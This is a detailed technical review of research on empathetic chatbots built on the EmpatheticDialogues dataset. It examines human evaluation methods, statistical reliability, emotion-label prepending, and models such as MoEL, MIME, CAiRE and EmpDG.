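Perplexity, P@1,100 and BLEU compare a model with the human Listener, so they reward empathy only where that Listener showed some. When the Listener answered "nice" to the Speaker with the favourite meal, a model that also wrote "nice" would have a BLEU-1 of 100, and one that warmly asked about the meal would probably have 0. In 2018 there was no established program for scoring the empathy of a reply (EPITOME came two years later), so Rashkin and colleagues paid people to judge the replies.

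The raters were 221 workers in the United States, again from Mechanical Turk. Each saw at least one set of ten examples, drawn at random from the test set, and had to finish rating one before seeing the next. Each of the ten replies came from a different, randomly chosen model. Every model received at least 100 ratings on each of three questions:

- **Empathy:** did the replies show an understanding of how the Speaker felt?
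- **Relevance:** did they seem appropriate to the conversation and on topic?
- **Fluency:** could the rater understand them, and did the language seem accurate?

The scale ran from 1 ("not at all") through 3 ("somewhat") to 5 ("very much"). Mixing the models within each set spreads the effect of an unusually harsh or generous rater over many models. But a rater who sees only one reply per model can't notice if that model gives everyone the same answer.

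Lee and colleagues object that relevance and fluency have nothing to do with empathy. They are right about fluency. The reply "Why would anyone promote you?" to a Speaker talking about a promotion deserves a 5 for fluency and a high score for relevance, but a 1 for empathy. Relevance is somewhat connected to empathy, though, because a reply that ignores the Speaker's story can hardly show an understanding of it.

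That leaves one question to cover everything psychologists mean by empathy. Rashkin and colleagues labelled it "Empathy/Sympathy", and a rater might give a 4 both to a reply that expresses sorrow and to one that identifies why the Speaker is upset. The score therefore cannot distinguish affective from cognitive empathy, and Lee and colleagues point out that researchers cannot learn from it what to improve. It also reflects an onlooker's opinion rather than the Speaker's. Even so, it is the only measure in the original test on which the callous reply to the promotion story is certain to do badly.

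### The preference test

Rashkin and colleagues also asked workers to compare replies directly. In the preprint, each worker saw two models' replies to the same context in random order and chose the better one, "equal" or "neither". Each pair of models received at least 50 judgements. All 12 of the later systems in Lee and colleagues' survey went through some version of this A/B test. Lin and colleagues, for example, sampled 100 dialogues for each pair of models and had three workers judge each one, counting it as a tie if both replies were good or both were bad.

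A direct comparison can reveal a small difference that two separate ratings would miss, because the same judge sees both replies to the same context. But the judge picks the better reply, not necessarily the more empathetic one, so a model may win because it is more fluent or more specific. The preprint also used only contexts where the two models gave different replies, so two models that agreed nine times out of ten could look very different.

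The number of comparisons also grows quickly as systems are added. The preprint compared every pair among 14 models and the human replies, a total of 105 pairs and at least 5,250 judgements. Rating each of the 15 separately takes as few as 1,500 judgements. Later papers mostly compare a new system with a few others.

A check for whether a result could be due to chance can ignore ties. If two models are equally good, the difference between wins and losses will usually be smaller than twice the square root of their sum. With 120 wins, 100 losses and 80 ties, the difference is 20 and the threshold is 2 × √220 ≈ 30, so the result could easily be chance. The true threshold is probably higher, because three judgements of the same dialogue are not fully independent.

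### How large a gap has to be

Each average rating in the original experiments comes with a standard error, usually between 0.1 and 0.15. This is the typical distance between the average of a sample and the average that unlimited ratings would give. For n ratings with standard deviation s, it is

SE = s / √n

With 100 ratings, a standard error of 0.12 means that individual ratings vary by about 1.2 points. A comparison of two models involves the errors of both:

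SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If two models' scores each have a standard error of 0.1, the standard error of the difference between them is 0.14. By the usual convention, a gap has to be about twice its standard error before one can reasonably rule out chance, so the models need to differ by nearly 0.3 points. The threshold is 0.33 if each score has a standard error of 0.12, and 0.39 if each has one of 0.14, so a third of a point is a good rule of thumb. Showing that a gap of 0.1 is real would take about 1,100 ratings per model.

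The preprint's results use bold type for every model within one standard error of the best, which can mislead. A model that trails by 0.15 loses its bold type, but two equally good models would differ by 0.15 or more in over a quarter of comparisons. Testing many models adds to the problem, because twelve equally good models form 66 pairs, and about three of those pairs would differ significantly at the usual 5% level by chance.

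Standard errors also don't account for differences between rounds of rating. The basic fine-tuned retrieval model has identical automatic scores in the preprint and the 2019 version, so it is almost certainly the same model. Its empathy rating was 3.27 in the preprint and 3.76 in 2019, a gap of nearly three standard errors. Human replies averaged 4.19 both times, so the second group of raters wasn't simply more generous. Comparing ratings from different rounds is therefore unreliable even when the gap exceeds a third of a point, and comparing ratings from different papers is even less reliable.

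## What the first experiments found

The first experiments on EmpatheticDialogues tested how much the dataset improves a chatbot, and whether adding a guess at the Speaker's emotion improves it further. The dataset clearly helped, but the guesses may not have helped at all. Rashkin and colleagues published these results in 2019, using models with 84 to 217 million parameters, a modest size even then.

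### The models and what they cost

All the models were first pretrained on the Reddit comments. The basic retrieval model used the Transformer design of Mazaré and colleagues, with four layers. About 75 million of its 84.3 million parameters are word vectors (250,000 words with 300 numbers each), which leaves about nine million for the Transformer layers.

The other retrieval model used BERT, a network Google had pretrained on books and Wikipedia. According to the code in Facebook's *EmpatheticDialogues*, the model has two separate copies of BERT, one for the context and one for the candidate replies, which is why it is so much larger.

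| Model | Parameters | Pretraining on Reddit | Fine-tuning on EmpatheticDialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval Transformer | 84.3 million | 2.5 days, 8 processors | 30 minutes, 1 processor |
| Retrieval with BERT | 217 million | 13.5 days, 8 processors | 1 hour, 8 processors |
| Generative Transformer | 85.1 million | 2 days, 32 processors | 1 hour, 1 processor |

In processor-hours, fine-tuning never added more than about a third of one percent to the cost of the Reddit pretraining.

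### A better list of replies

The easiest improvement required no further training. The pretrained retrieval Transformer received an empathy rating of 2.82 out of 5 when it chose its replies from Reddit comments. When Rashkin and colleagues had the same model choose from replies in the EmpatheticDialogues training data instead, its rating rose to 3.45. This gap is nearly four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

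They also tried a combined list, and repeated the tests after fine-tuning. The full set of empathy ratings is in the appendix to the paper:

| Retrieval model | Reddit replies | Both | EmpatheticDialogues replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, pretrained only | 2.82 | 3.16 | 3.45 |
| Transformer, fine-tuned | 2.51 | 3.06 | 3.76 |
| BERT, pretrained only | 3.06 | 3.49 | 3.43 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 2.90 | 3.46 | 3.71 |

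Fine-tuning did not help when the models still had to choose their replies from Reddit. Both models' ratings fell slightly, but by less than the third of a point needed for a reliable difference. A retrieval model can learn what a sympathetic reply looks like and still have no suitable reply to choose. Much of the empathy that raters saw in these models therefore came from the human Listeners who wrote the EmpatheticDialogues candidates.

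With the better list, fine-tuning raised the Transformer from 3.45 to 3.76 and BERT from 3.43 to 3.71. A slightly larger Transformer, with five layers, rose from 3.47 to 3.81. Any one of these gains could be luck, but it is unlikely that all three are, since their average of 0.31 is about three times its standard error.

The generative model could improve only through training. Fine-tuning raised its empathy rating from 2.31 to 3.25, the largest such gain in the study. Human replies averaged 4.19.

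Fine-tuning also improved the automatic scores. P@1,100 rose from 43% to 57% for the retrieval Transformer and from 50% to 66% for BERT, while the generative model's perplexity fell from 27.96 to 21.24. These gains are less surprising, because fine-tuning trains a model to predict the same kind of Listener replies that the test uses.

The comparison across model sizes was probably the most useful one for someone building a chatbot in 2019. The small retrieval Transformer was rated 3.76 after half an hour of fine-tuning. BERT without fine-tuning, choosing from the same list of replies, was rated 3.43, despite having two and a half times as many parameters and over five times as much Reddit pretraining. The difference is borderline given the precision of the ratings, but the larger model certainly showed no advantage.

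### Does the improvement carry over to other conversations?

Rashkin and colleagues also tested how fine-tuning affected how well their retrieval Transformers predicted replies in DailyDialog and Reddit. In each test, they took both the contexts and the 100 candidate replies from the same source.

| P@1,100 | DailyDialog | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Four layers, pretrained only | 39.0% | 59.0% |
| Four layers, fine-tuned | 44.6% | 56.3% |
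| Five layers, pretrained only | 42.3% | 61.6% |
| Five layers, fine-tuned | 49.0% | 58.7% |

Some loss on Reddit was to be expected, since the models had trained directly on it. They lost only about three points, compared with the nine-point loss Mazaré and colleagues found there after fine-tuning on Persona-Chat, although the two experiments differ in other ways. BLEU rose slightly on both datasets, even Reddit.

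The benefits may generalize, and Rashkin and colleagues call the gain on DailyDialog an encouraging sign of this, but it is weak evidence that empathy generalizes. Most of DailyDialog's utterances carry no emotion label, so a model could improve there simply by getting used to private conversations in which two people take turns, which are absent from Reddit. Nobody rated the empathy of the replies in this test.

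### Putting a predicted label in front of the message

In the next experiments, the model also received an emotion label. The correct label is hidden during testing, so Rashkin and colleagues trained a simple classifier called fastText to predict it, using the situation descriptions in the training data. They then ran each conversation through the classifier and put the most likely label in front of the text, a method they call "prepending". For example, "I finally got promoted!" became "proud I finally got promoted!" They fine-tuned the dialogue model on the altered text as before, without changing its design.

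For retrieval models, the classifier also labeled each candidate reply, so a model could learn which pairs of labels go together. The preprint's reason is that some emotions are fitting responses to others. Joy, for example, is often met with joy.

The classifier found the correct label for only 43% of the situation descriptions. Some of its mistakes would have been close in meaning, such as "excited" for "joyful", but a dialogue model trained this way must often have received a word that the Speaker would not have chosen.

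To see whether the emotion mattered, Rashkin's team trained a second classifier to predict topics instead, using 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from old internet discussion groups. They prepended the predicted topic in the same way. The possible topics in Facebook's code include "baseball", "guns", "motorcycles" and "atheism". There is no topic for family, school or work, so a story about a promotion gets the closest available topic, even if it fits poorly.

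| Empathy rating after fine-tuning | No label | Predicted emotion | Predicted topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval Transformer | 3.76 | 3.44 | 3.72 |
| Retrieval with BERT | 3.71 | 3.93 | 4.03 |
| Generative Transformer | 3.25 | 3.16 | 3.09 |

The middle column isn't the highest in any row, though it should be if knowing the emotion made replies more empathetic. The emotion label lowered the small retrieval model's rating by 0.32, and the topic label raised BERT's by the same amount. Both differences are about twice their standard error, so the evidence that a newsgroup topic label helps BERT is as strong as the evidence that an emotion label harms the smaller model.

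Rashkin and colleagues suggest that model size may explain these results, since models with more capacity may be able to use an outside classifier where smaller ones can't. They add that confirming this would take more extensive experiments with large models.

The appendix gives some reason to doubt even that much. It adds versions with the three or five most likely labels in front, for a total of nine models with emotions and nine with topics. The emotion models average 3.52 for empathy, the topic models 3.54, and the three models without labels 3.57. These figures are hard to reconcile with an average advantage for emotions of much more than 0.1. The highest-rated BERT model used five emotion labels (4.08), but the highest-rated four-layer generative model used five newsgroup topics (3.46).

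### Why would a newsgroup topic help?

Adding an emotion or topic label may not have helped. With so many model versions, a few will get unusually high ratings by chance, and P@1,100, the share of times a model picks the true reply from 100 candidates, shows no real change. BERT scored 65.9% without a label and 66.0% with either an emotion or a topic label.

If the effect is real, topic labels may have made the replies more relevant, which was the reason for trying them. When "medicine" appears in front of both a Speaker's story and a candidate reply, the model has an extra hint that the two match. Raters may then have rated the replies as more empathetic because they fitted the story. This would work only for retrieval, and the single topic label did not help the generative model.

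A third possibility is that the content of the extra word hardly matters, and that adding any word to the start of every text slightly changed how BERT fine-tuned. Prepending a random word, or the same word every time, would have tested this, but the paper has no such comparison.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from a label of this kind. The classifier computes its guess f(x) from the context x, which the dialogue model already has. For a model that makes perfect use of the context,

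p(y | x, f(x)) = p(y | x)

so the guess adds nothing to its prediction of the reply y. Real models fall short of this ideal, and the classifier had learned from situation descriptions that the dialogue model never saw, so there was some room for improvement. But one would then expect the most help for the small Transformer, which has the most trouble working out a feeling by itself, and it was BERT that seemed to benefit. Unless small models are also worse at using the hint, the pattern is the wrong way round.

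The two BERT models scored 4.03 and 4.08 for empathy, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 4.19 for human replies. Their relevance scores of 3.98 and 4.10, however, were significantly lower than the human score of 4.55. The models could choose only from replies written by people who had been told to be empathetic, so the tone was usually right even when the reply had been written for a different story.

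### Replies that failed

In one of the paper's examples, a parent writes that their son has failed his exams and that they don't know what to do. BERT's reply, chosen from Reddit before fine-tuning, is "Hopefully his mistakes can help you know what not to do on the tests." When the choices come from EmpatheticDialogues, its reply is "Oh no! I'm so sorry! I hope you could pull your grade up!" This is much kinder, but it was evidently written for a student. After fine-tuning with predicted emotions, the model's reply expresses sympathy and includes a question about whether the son has started school already. The topic version arguably gives the best reply, a question about whether he can take the exam again.

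Another Speaker says that someone came to their door with a gun. The pretrained generative model replies, "I'm not sure if you're joking or not," and the version with a predicted topic replies, "I'm glad to hear that." The fine-tuned model's reply, "Oh no! What did you do?", is the only one of the three that expresses alarm.

That last reply is worse than what relevance or fluency problems would normally cause, and a frightened person might reasonably stop talking to the chatbot after reading it. Yet the model that wrote it averaged 3.09 for empathy, which is not reliably different from the 3.25 for the model without labels. An average of about 100 ratings can't show how often a model makes a mistake this bad.

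### A result that reversed

In the preprint, *I Know the Feeling*, emotion labels seemed to help. The evidence was clearest for the retrieval Transformer, whose four versions with labels were all rated above the one without. In the 2019 paper, all four are rated below it. The automatic scores for all five are the same in both papers, so apparently only the human ratings are new.

| Retrieval Transformer, fine-tuned | Preprint | 2019 |
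|---|---|---|
| No label | 3.27 | 3.76 |
| Emotion prediction as a second training task | 3.58 | 3.63 |
| One predicted emotion in front | 3.51 | 3.44 |
| Three predicted emotions in front | 3.62 | 3.54 |
| Five predicted emotions in front | 3.52 | 3.42 |

None of the ratings for the models with labels changed by more than 0.1 between rounds, but the rating for the model without labels changed much more. On average, the models with labels scored 0.29 higher than the model without them in the first round and 0.25 lower in the second, so the two differences nearly cancel out. The preprint's main finding seems to have rested largely on an unusually low first rating for the model without labels. That model's second rating may have been unusually high, in which case the apparent harm from labels in the 2019 paper isn't real either.

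### Two deeper ways to use emotion

The second row of that table shows the multitask model, which adds a layer of only 9,600 weights (300 inputs for each of 32 labels). In 2019 its empathy rating was 3.63 for the small retrieval model (3.76 without multitask training), 3.80 for BERT (3.71 without) and 3.36 for generation (3.25 without). None of these differences is close to reliable. The generative model also became worse at predicting the reference replies, with perplexity rising from 21.24 to 24.07, perhaps because part of its training now went into the labels.

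The ensemble version added emotional knowledge from DeepMoji, a network that other researchers had trained to predict which emoji appears in a tweet. Rashkin and colleagues joined DeepMoji's representation of the text to their own encoder's and passed the combined vector through a linear layer. They kept DeepMoji and their encoder fixed and trained only the linear layer and, for generation, the decoder.

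Retrieval got worse, with P@1,100 falling from 56.9% to 52.7%. Generation improved on every measure. Perplexity fell to 19.05, average BLEU rose from 6.27 to 6.83, and the empathy rating rose from 3.25 to 3.42, though the empathy gain is again too small to rely on.

The ensemble's gains may come partly from its larger size and additional training, as the paper notes, and not only from what DeepMoji learned about emotion. Further training DeepMoji on the EmpatheticDialogues labels made no difference (perplexity 19.10). The five-layer generative model, which uses no emotion labels, did better than the ensemble, with a perplexity of 16.55, a BLEU of 8.06 and an empathy rating of 3.61. The extra layer may not account for all of this improvement, because the five-layer model also trained with a learning rate a tenth as large, so each training step changed its parameters less.

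The appendix calls the multitask, five-label and ensemble results for generation "too inconsistent to be conclusive". That seems right, and it also applies to the results with a single emotion label.

### What later researchers made of the label

The single-label version, EmoPrepend-1, became a standard point of comparison, though researchers did not always use the name for the same design. *EmpDG* reports an empathy rating of 3.29 for a model of that name and 3.15 for a plain Transformer. But it describes the model as a Transformer trained jointly with an emotion classifier, which is the multitask design, and does not mention putting a word in front of the message. *Empathetic Dialog Generation with Fine-Grained Intents* (2021) left out EmoPrepend-1 because raters had preferred the plain fine-tuned model. For the generative models in question, the ratings differed by 0.09.

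The strongest evidence for prepending comes from *ValueNet* (2021), which introduced a dataset about human values and tried the method on two stronger generative models. Prepending the predicted emotion reduced perplexity from 14.74 to 14.46 for GPT-2 and from 13.48 to 12.32 for DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on Reddit conversations. In the original experiments, prepending had increased perplexity. A more accurate emotion classifier reduced perplexity slightly further, to 14.01 and 12.12, which suggests that the label's meaning had some effect. However, these figures only measure how well the models predict the human Listener's replies, and again there is no comparison with a topic label.

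*ER-EDF* (2026), which tested models that process speech, points to a different problem, which is that a label such as "proud" or "afraid" tells a model what the Speaker feels but not how a good listener would respond. Telling a model the user's emotion brought little benefit by itself. The best results came from combining the emotion with rules for how to respond to it, and those rules worked less well without the emotion. Replacing predicted emotion labels with correct ones helped only marginally on one dataset and made results slightly worse on the other.

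## Emotion labels as a training signal

The 2019 experiments used emotion labels simply, mainly as a second training task or as a predicted word placed before the message, and neither method reliably made the replies more empathetic. Other researchers soon tried more elaborate designs, most of which predict the Speaker's emotion from the context and use that prediction to guide the reply.

Whether this can work depends partly on how often the guess is right and partly on how the model uses a correct guess, because correctly labeling a Speaker as furious doesn't determine whether the reply should sound furious too.

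### How predictable the labels are

When Rashkin and colleagues tried classifiers on the situation descriptions, fastText was right 43% of the time and DeepMoji 48%. Without its earlier training on emojis, DeepMoji reached only 40%.

A chatbot has to infer the emotion from the dialogue. MoEL, the system by Lin and colleagues, ranked the correct label first 38% of the time, in its top three 63% of the time and in its top five 74% of the time. Random guessing would put the correct label in the top three about 9% of the time and in the top five about 16%. Lin and colleagues attribute the errors to labels that occur in similar contexts, such as "annoyed", "angry" and "furious".

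In *The Emotional Spectrum of LLMs*, De Grandi, Ravenda and colleagues (2024) built RACLETTE by fine-tuning Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, to write the Speaker's emotion as a word before writing its reply. They sampled ten guesses for each Speaker message and added up the guesses over the conversation. They scored each label by F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the conversations with that label and seldom uses the label elsewhere. Scores ranged from highs of 0.85 for "jealous", 0.82 for "embarrassed" and 0.81 for "lonely" to lows of 0.32 for "afraid", 0.30 for "angry" and 0.26 for "joyful".

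"Afraid" is a difficult label mostly because "terrified" is also an option. The published figures imply that RACLETTE predicted "terrified" for about 120 conversations, although only 71 had that label, and "afraid" for about 34, although 70 had it. That is about 154 predictions for 141 conversations, so the model apparently recognised fear fairly well but labelled most of it "terrified".

Some of the wrong guesses are close to the label. One Speaker wrote, "I couldn't wait to go to the concert", and seven of the ten guesses were "anticipating", but the label is "excited". In other cases, the first message doesn't reveal the emotion. A Speaker who begins with "a deep craving for Chik-Fil-A" could be feeling almost anything, and RACLETTE's ten guesses covered six labels. Only the next message, about an empty car park on a Sunday, makes it clear that the Speaker was disappointed, and the Listener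 has to reply before seeing it. No classifier could get every label right from such openings, and without a human score for comparison, it is hard to say how much classifiers could still improve.

Pretraining made the largest difference. MoEL and two similar systems, *EmpDG* and the one that Majumder, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *MIME*, introduced, learned almost everything from EmpatheticDialogues itself. Three others started from networks that had already read a great deal of text:

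- CAiRE, which Lin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *CAiRE*, built on the language model GPT.
- RoBERTa-GPT2, from Liu, Maier and colleagues (2021), in *Empathetic Dialogue Generation with Pre-trained RoBERTa-GPT2 and External Knowledge*. It reads the context with RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and writes the reply with GPT-2.
- The emotion classifier in a Stanford chatbot for Amazon's Alexa, which *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) describes. It also uses RoBERTa.

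| System | What it reads | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | Situation description | 43% |
| DeepMoji | Situation description | 48% |
| MoEL | Dialogue so far | 38% |
| MIME | Dialogue so far | 34% |
| EmpDG | Dialogue so far | 34% |
| CAiRE | Dialogue so far | 52% |
| RoBERTa-GPT2 | Dialogue so far | 52% |
| Stanford's Alexa chatbot | Speaker's first message | 61.5% |
| RACLETTE | Single Speaker messages | 56% |
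| RACLETTE | Whole conversation | 59% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the systems read different text. RACLETTE, for example, scored 59% using input that included messages the Speaker sent after the first replies. A chatbot would not have those messages when writing its first reply.

Liu and colleagues' result for RoBERTa alone looks doubtful. They report that RoBERTa reached 34.4% when trained only to predict the label, and that attaching the GPT-2 decoder raised this to 52.6% (51.5% in the full system, which also uses outside knowledge). They conclude that the combination helps a model recognise emotions. But the Stanford team reached 61.5% with RoBERTa and no such decoder. First messages may be easier to classify than later ones, though probably not by 27 points, so it seems more likely that something went wrong when Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa by itself.

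The Stanford classifier had the correct label among its top five guesses 92% of the time, and it too mixed up "angry" with "furious" and "terrified" with "afraid". None of the 32 labels means "no particular emotion", so the classifier also found emotions in neutral remarks. The benchmark doesn't reveal this problem because every conversation in EmpatheticDialogues has an emotion by design, while many conversations with a chatbot don't.

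### MoEL: a decoder for every emotion

Lin and colleagues thought that a single decoder responding to every kind of emotion would tend to give generic replies. Their model, MoEL (Mixture of Empathetic Listeners), has 32 decoders, one for each emotion label, and another that all emotions share.

The first component is the emotion tracker, a Transformer encoder that reads the context with an extra marker at the front. The vector at the marker's position, q, serves as a summary of the dialogue. Each emotion i has a vector of its own, kᵢ, which the model learns. The dot products of q with these vectors become weights that add up to 1:

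pᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

All the decoders then read the encoded context and the reply as far as it has got, and each produces its own vector, Vᵢ. The shared decoder's vector, V₀, always counts in full, and the others count according to their weights:

V = V₀ + Σᵢ pᵢ Vᵢ

One last decoder, the "meta listener", takes the combined vector and gives a probability for every possible next word.

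This example uses invented numbers and only three emotions. A Speaker writes about a promotion. Each vector has two entries, the first pushing the reply toward congratulations and the second toward a question. Real vectors in MoEL have 300 entries without a plain meaning.

| | q · kᵢ | Weight pᵢ | Decoder's vector Vᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proud | 2.0 | 0.705 | (1.0, 0.0) |
| Surprised | 1.0 | 0.259 | (0.0, 1.0) |
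| Afraid | −1.0 | 0.035 | (−1.0, 0.5) |
| Shared decoder | – | 1 | (0.2, 0.1) |

The first entry of the combined vector is 0.2 + 0.705 − 0.035 = 0.87, and the second is 0.1 + 0.259 + 0.018 = 0.38. The reply will mostly congratulate the Speaker and may add a question. If the tracker had swapped the scores for "proud" and "afraid", the result would be (−0.47, 0.71), and the reply would be a worried question instead of congratulations.

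Training minimises the sum of two losses, with equal weight:

L = −log pₑ − log p(y | x)

The first loss is small when the tracker gives the true label e a high weight. In the example it is −log 0.705 = 0.35. The second is the usual loss for the human Listener's reply y, given the context x.

At the start of training this arrangement has a problem. The tracker's weights are close to random, so a story about grief may end up training the decoder for pride. Lin and colleagues therefore replaced the predicted weights with the true label some of the time, with a probability that falls as training goes on:

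ε = 0.001 + 0.999 × exp(−t / 10,000)

Here t is the number of training steps. The model gets the true label every time at first, 37% of the time after 10,000 steps and 5% after 30,000. By then the last decoder has had to adapt to the diffuse and sometimes mistaken weights it will receive at test time.

Lin and colleagues showed that the decoders had learned different behaviour by keeping the context fixed and giving all the weight to one decoder at a time. When a Speaker had tried to cheer up a friend's baby with a scraped knee, the "caring" decoder produced praise for the Speaker, the "sad" one produced "so sorry to hear that", and the "proud" one produced "that was awesome!" Misjudging the Speaker's emotion can therefore lead to a badly inappropriate reply. In an example from Majumder and colleagues, a Speaker's relationship has just ended after eight years, and MoEL replies, "oh wow, that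 must have been very exciting!"

Lin and colleagues compared MoEL's replies with those of a plain Transformer and a multitask Transformer, which has the same tracker and label loss as MoEL but only one decoder. Three workers rated each system's replies in 100 dialogues.

| | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 3.32 | 3.47 | 3.52 |
| Multitask Transformer | 3.36 | 3.57 | 3.31 |
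| MoEL | 3.44 | 3.70 | 3.47 |
| Human Listeners | 3.93 | 3.93 | 3.35 |

MoEL has the highest empathy rating of the three models, but it leads the other two by only 0.08 and 0.12. If the 300 ratings per system vary as much as those in the original experiments, a gap would have to be about 0.2 to be reliable. Only MoEL's lead over the plain Transformer in relevance is that large. The raters also found the human replies less fluent than those of two of the models, which makes the ratings harder to trust.

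The direct comparisons are more informative. Workers preferred MoEL to the plain Transformer in 37.3% of judgements and the Transformer in 18.7% (about 112 to 56), a gap well beyond chance. MoEL also beat the multitask model by 36.7% to 32.6% (about 110 to 98), but that gap could easily be luck. Only the second comparison tests the 32 decoders, and they made no clear difference.

### MIME: mixing a mirrored emotion with its opposite

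Majumder and colleagues objected that MoEL treats the 32 emotions as a flat list. They assumed that empathetic replies often mimic the Speaker's emotion, to a degree that depends on whether it is positive or negative. In their view, good news mostly calls for a positive reply, while bad news calls for a mix of shared negativity and comfort.

MIME sorts the labels into 13 positive and 19 negative ones. Majumder and colleagues say they split them by intuition, and some of the choices are odd. "Nostalgic", "sentimental" and "anticipating" are negative, while "surprised" is positive. These four labels cover about 14% of the training conversations. The human Listeners seem to have seen anticipation more positively, since Rashkin and colleagues report that the content words they used most in those conversations were "sounds", "good" and "hope".

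The model encodes the context much as MoEL does and predicts the label by comparing the context vector c with 32 learned emotion vectors. It then forms two mixtures of emotions for the reply, one from each group. Each mixture starts from a random draw:

z = μ(c) + r ⊙ σ(c)

The model computes an average μ and a spread σ from the context, then calculates z = μ + σ ⊙ r, where r is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Another layer turns z into weights over the labels in the group, and the weighted sum of their emotion vectors represents the mixture. Because r is random, the same story about a promotion may lead to a mostly proud mixture one time and a mostly grateful one the next. Majumder and colleagues added this randomness because they found MoEL's replies generic and repetitive.

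The mixture from the Speaker's own group is the mimicking representation, and the mixture from the other group is the non-mimicking one. For a proud Speaker the positive mixture mimics, and for a devastated Speaker the negative one does. In the test the predicted label decides which is which. The model attaches each mixture to every word of the encoded context and passes the two versions through a second encoder, which gives M (mimicking) and M̃ (non-mimicking). A gate then decides how much of each to let through:

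g = sigmoid(W [M ; M̃] + b)

The sigmoid function keeps every entry of g between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the joined vectors [M ; M̃] by g, and one more layer merges the result for the decoder, which generates the reply. In principle, the gate can add a little hope to a reply to terrible news. But EmpatheticDialogues does not label the Listener's emotion, so the model has to learn useful proportions from the wording of the human replies.

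MIME's training loss is the sum of the label loss, the reply loss and one loss for each group's random draw. With a single reply decoder, MIME has 17.8 million parameters, compared with MoEL's 23.1 million.

Three annotators rated replies to 128 contexts, four per emotion label. For empathy, MIME averaged 3.87, MoEL 3.71 and the multitask Transformer 3.67. For relevance, the scores were 3.60, 3.32 and 3.47, so MoEL scored below the multitask Transformer, which it had outperformed in its own study. MIME's lead over MoEL is clear for relevance and borderline for empathy. In direct comparisons, MIME won about 50 of the 128 contexts against MoEL and lost about 36, a difference that could be due to chance. Its lead over the multitask Transformer was clearer, at about 54 to 31.

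The breakdown by type of emotion is awkward for the theory. MIME's special feature is the blend of sympathy and comfort for unhappy Speakers, yet it scored 3.80 on negative emotions and MoEL 3.76. Nearly all of its advantage came from positive emotions, where it led by 4.00 to 3.73. (At least one of MoEL's figures must be wrong, because its overall average of 3.71 is lower than both of its parts.)

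Majumder and colleagues also removed the two main ideas from the model:

| Version of MIME | Empathy | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| No grouping, no mimicry | 3.14 | 3.58 |
| Grouping only | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Grouping and mimicry | 3.87 | 3.60 |

The MIME paper credits emotion grouping with a 0.73-point gain in empathy, but that figure is the combined effect of grouping and mimicry. Grouping alone adds 0.53 points, and mimicry adds another 0.20. Part of the 0.53 may come from compensating for a weakness elsewhere in MIME's design, because the version with neither idea did much worse than the ordinary multitask model, and adding grouping only raised it to that model's level.

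### CAiRE and EmpDG

CAiRE uses the emotion label much more simply. Lin, Xu and their colleagues took a pretrained GPT, trained it on Persona-Chat and then fine-tuned it on EmpatheticDialogues with three losses. The model had to predict the words of the human reply, distinguish that reply from a random one, and classify the Speaker's emotion from the vector at a marker just before the reply. It has no separate decoders, and the predicted label doesn't feed into the reply, so the emotion loss can affect replies only through the network that both tasks share.

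CAiRE's average BLEU was 7.03, compared with 6.27 for the original fine-tuned model and 6.83 for the version that used DeepMoji. Lin, Xu and colleagues did not test CAiRE without the emotion loss, so the gain may come entirely from starting with a better language model.

*EmpDG* adds emotion at the level of words. It uses the NRC lexicon, a published list of words and the emotions people associate with them, to pick out emotional words in the context, and it also takes any adjectives the lexicon lacks. A second encoder reads only these words. The selection is rough, as when it keeps "grateful", "due", "incident" and "friend" from a message by a Speaker who is grateful for their family after an incident with a friend.

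The other addition is adversarial training, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated replies from human ones while the generator learns to make its replies harder to distinguish. EmpDG has two discriminators, one for the whole reply and one for its emotional words. Both also take the Speaker's next message as input, on the assumption that it shows how the Speaker received the reply. But the Speaker wrote that message after the human reply, so it contains no reaction to the model's reply.

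Three annotators rated empathy in 100 dialogues, scoring EmpDG at 3.58 and MoEL at 3.47. That gap is too small to rely on, as is EmpDG's 35.7% to 31.2% win in the direct comparison. The discriminators had a more visible effect on variety. Removing them lowered distinct-2 from 6.94 to 3.89 but improved perplexity from 34.18 to 32.66.

### Should a reply mirror the Speaker's emotion?

*Emotional Chatting Machine* had left open which emotion a chatbot should express. Mirroring the Speaker's emotion is the simplest answer, and it usually works well for happy stories. When the Speaker with the concert tickets explained that the band was U2, RACLETTE wrote, "Wow, that's awesome! I've always wanted to go to a U2 concert!" De Grandi and colleagues compare this mirroring to the way emotions spread between people, and note that the model must have learned it from the human Listeners.

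Those Listeners did not mirror every emotion. In conversations labelled "anxious", Rashkin and colleagues found that the Speakers' most-used content words included "nervous", while the Listeners' were "oh", "good" and "hope". Reassurance is a natural response to worry, and an anxious reply could make matters worse. A Listener can't sensibly mirror loneliness either, since paying attention to the Speaker gives them both some company.

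Jealousy is a similar case. One Speaker envied a friend, a surgeon who earned 200,000 a year at 32. Majumder and colleagues present MIME's reply, "i would be so jealous!", as an improvement on the version without random sampling, which called the situation "a good idea". I agree, and some people would enjoy the solidarity. The human Listener instead disagreed with the feeling and pointed out that surgery is a very stressful job. That reply doesn't mirror the Speaker's jealousy, but it may have made the Speaker feel better.

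Mirroring also requires a single emotion to mirror, and many stories contain two. One Speaker, whose husband had lost his job, hoped he would soon find another, and the conversation is labeled "hopeful". In the experiment with MoEL's separate decoders, the "hopeful" decoder produced only a question about what kind of job it was. The "sad" decoder produced "i am so sorry . i am sure he will be fine", which Lin and colleagues considered more meaningful. Although the "sad" decoder didn't match the label, its response was better because it addressed the loss as well as the hope.

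Even MIME's broad division of emotions into positive and negative works poorly for "surprised", the most common label, because a surprise can be either. Majumder and colleagues acknowledge that MIME responds cheerfully to most surprised Speakers, including one who had just learned that someone they admired did not feel the same way. They suggest moving unpleasant surprises to a new label, "shocked".

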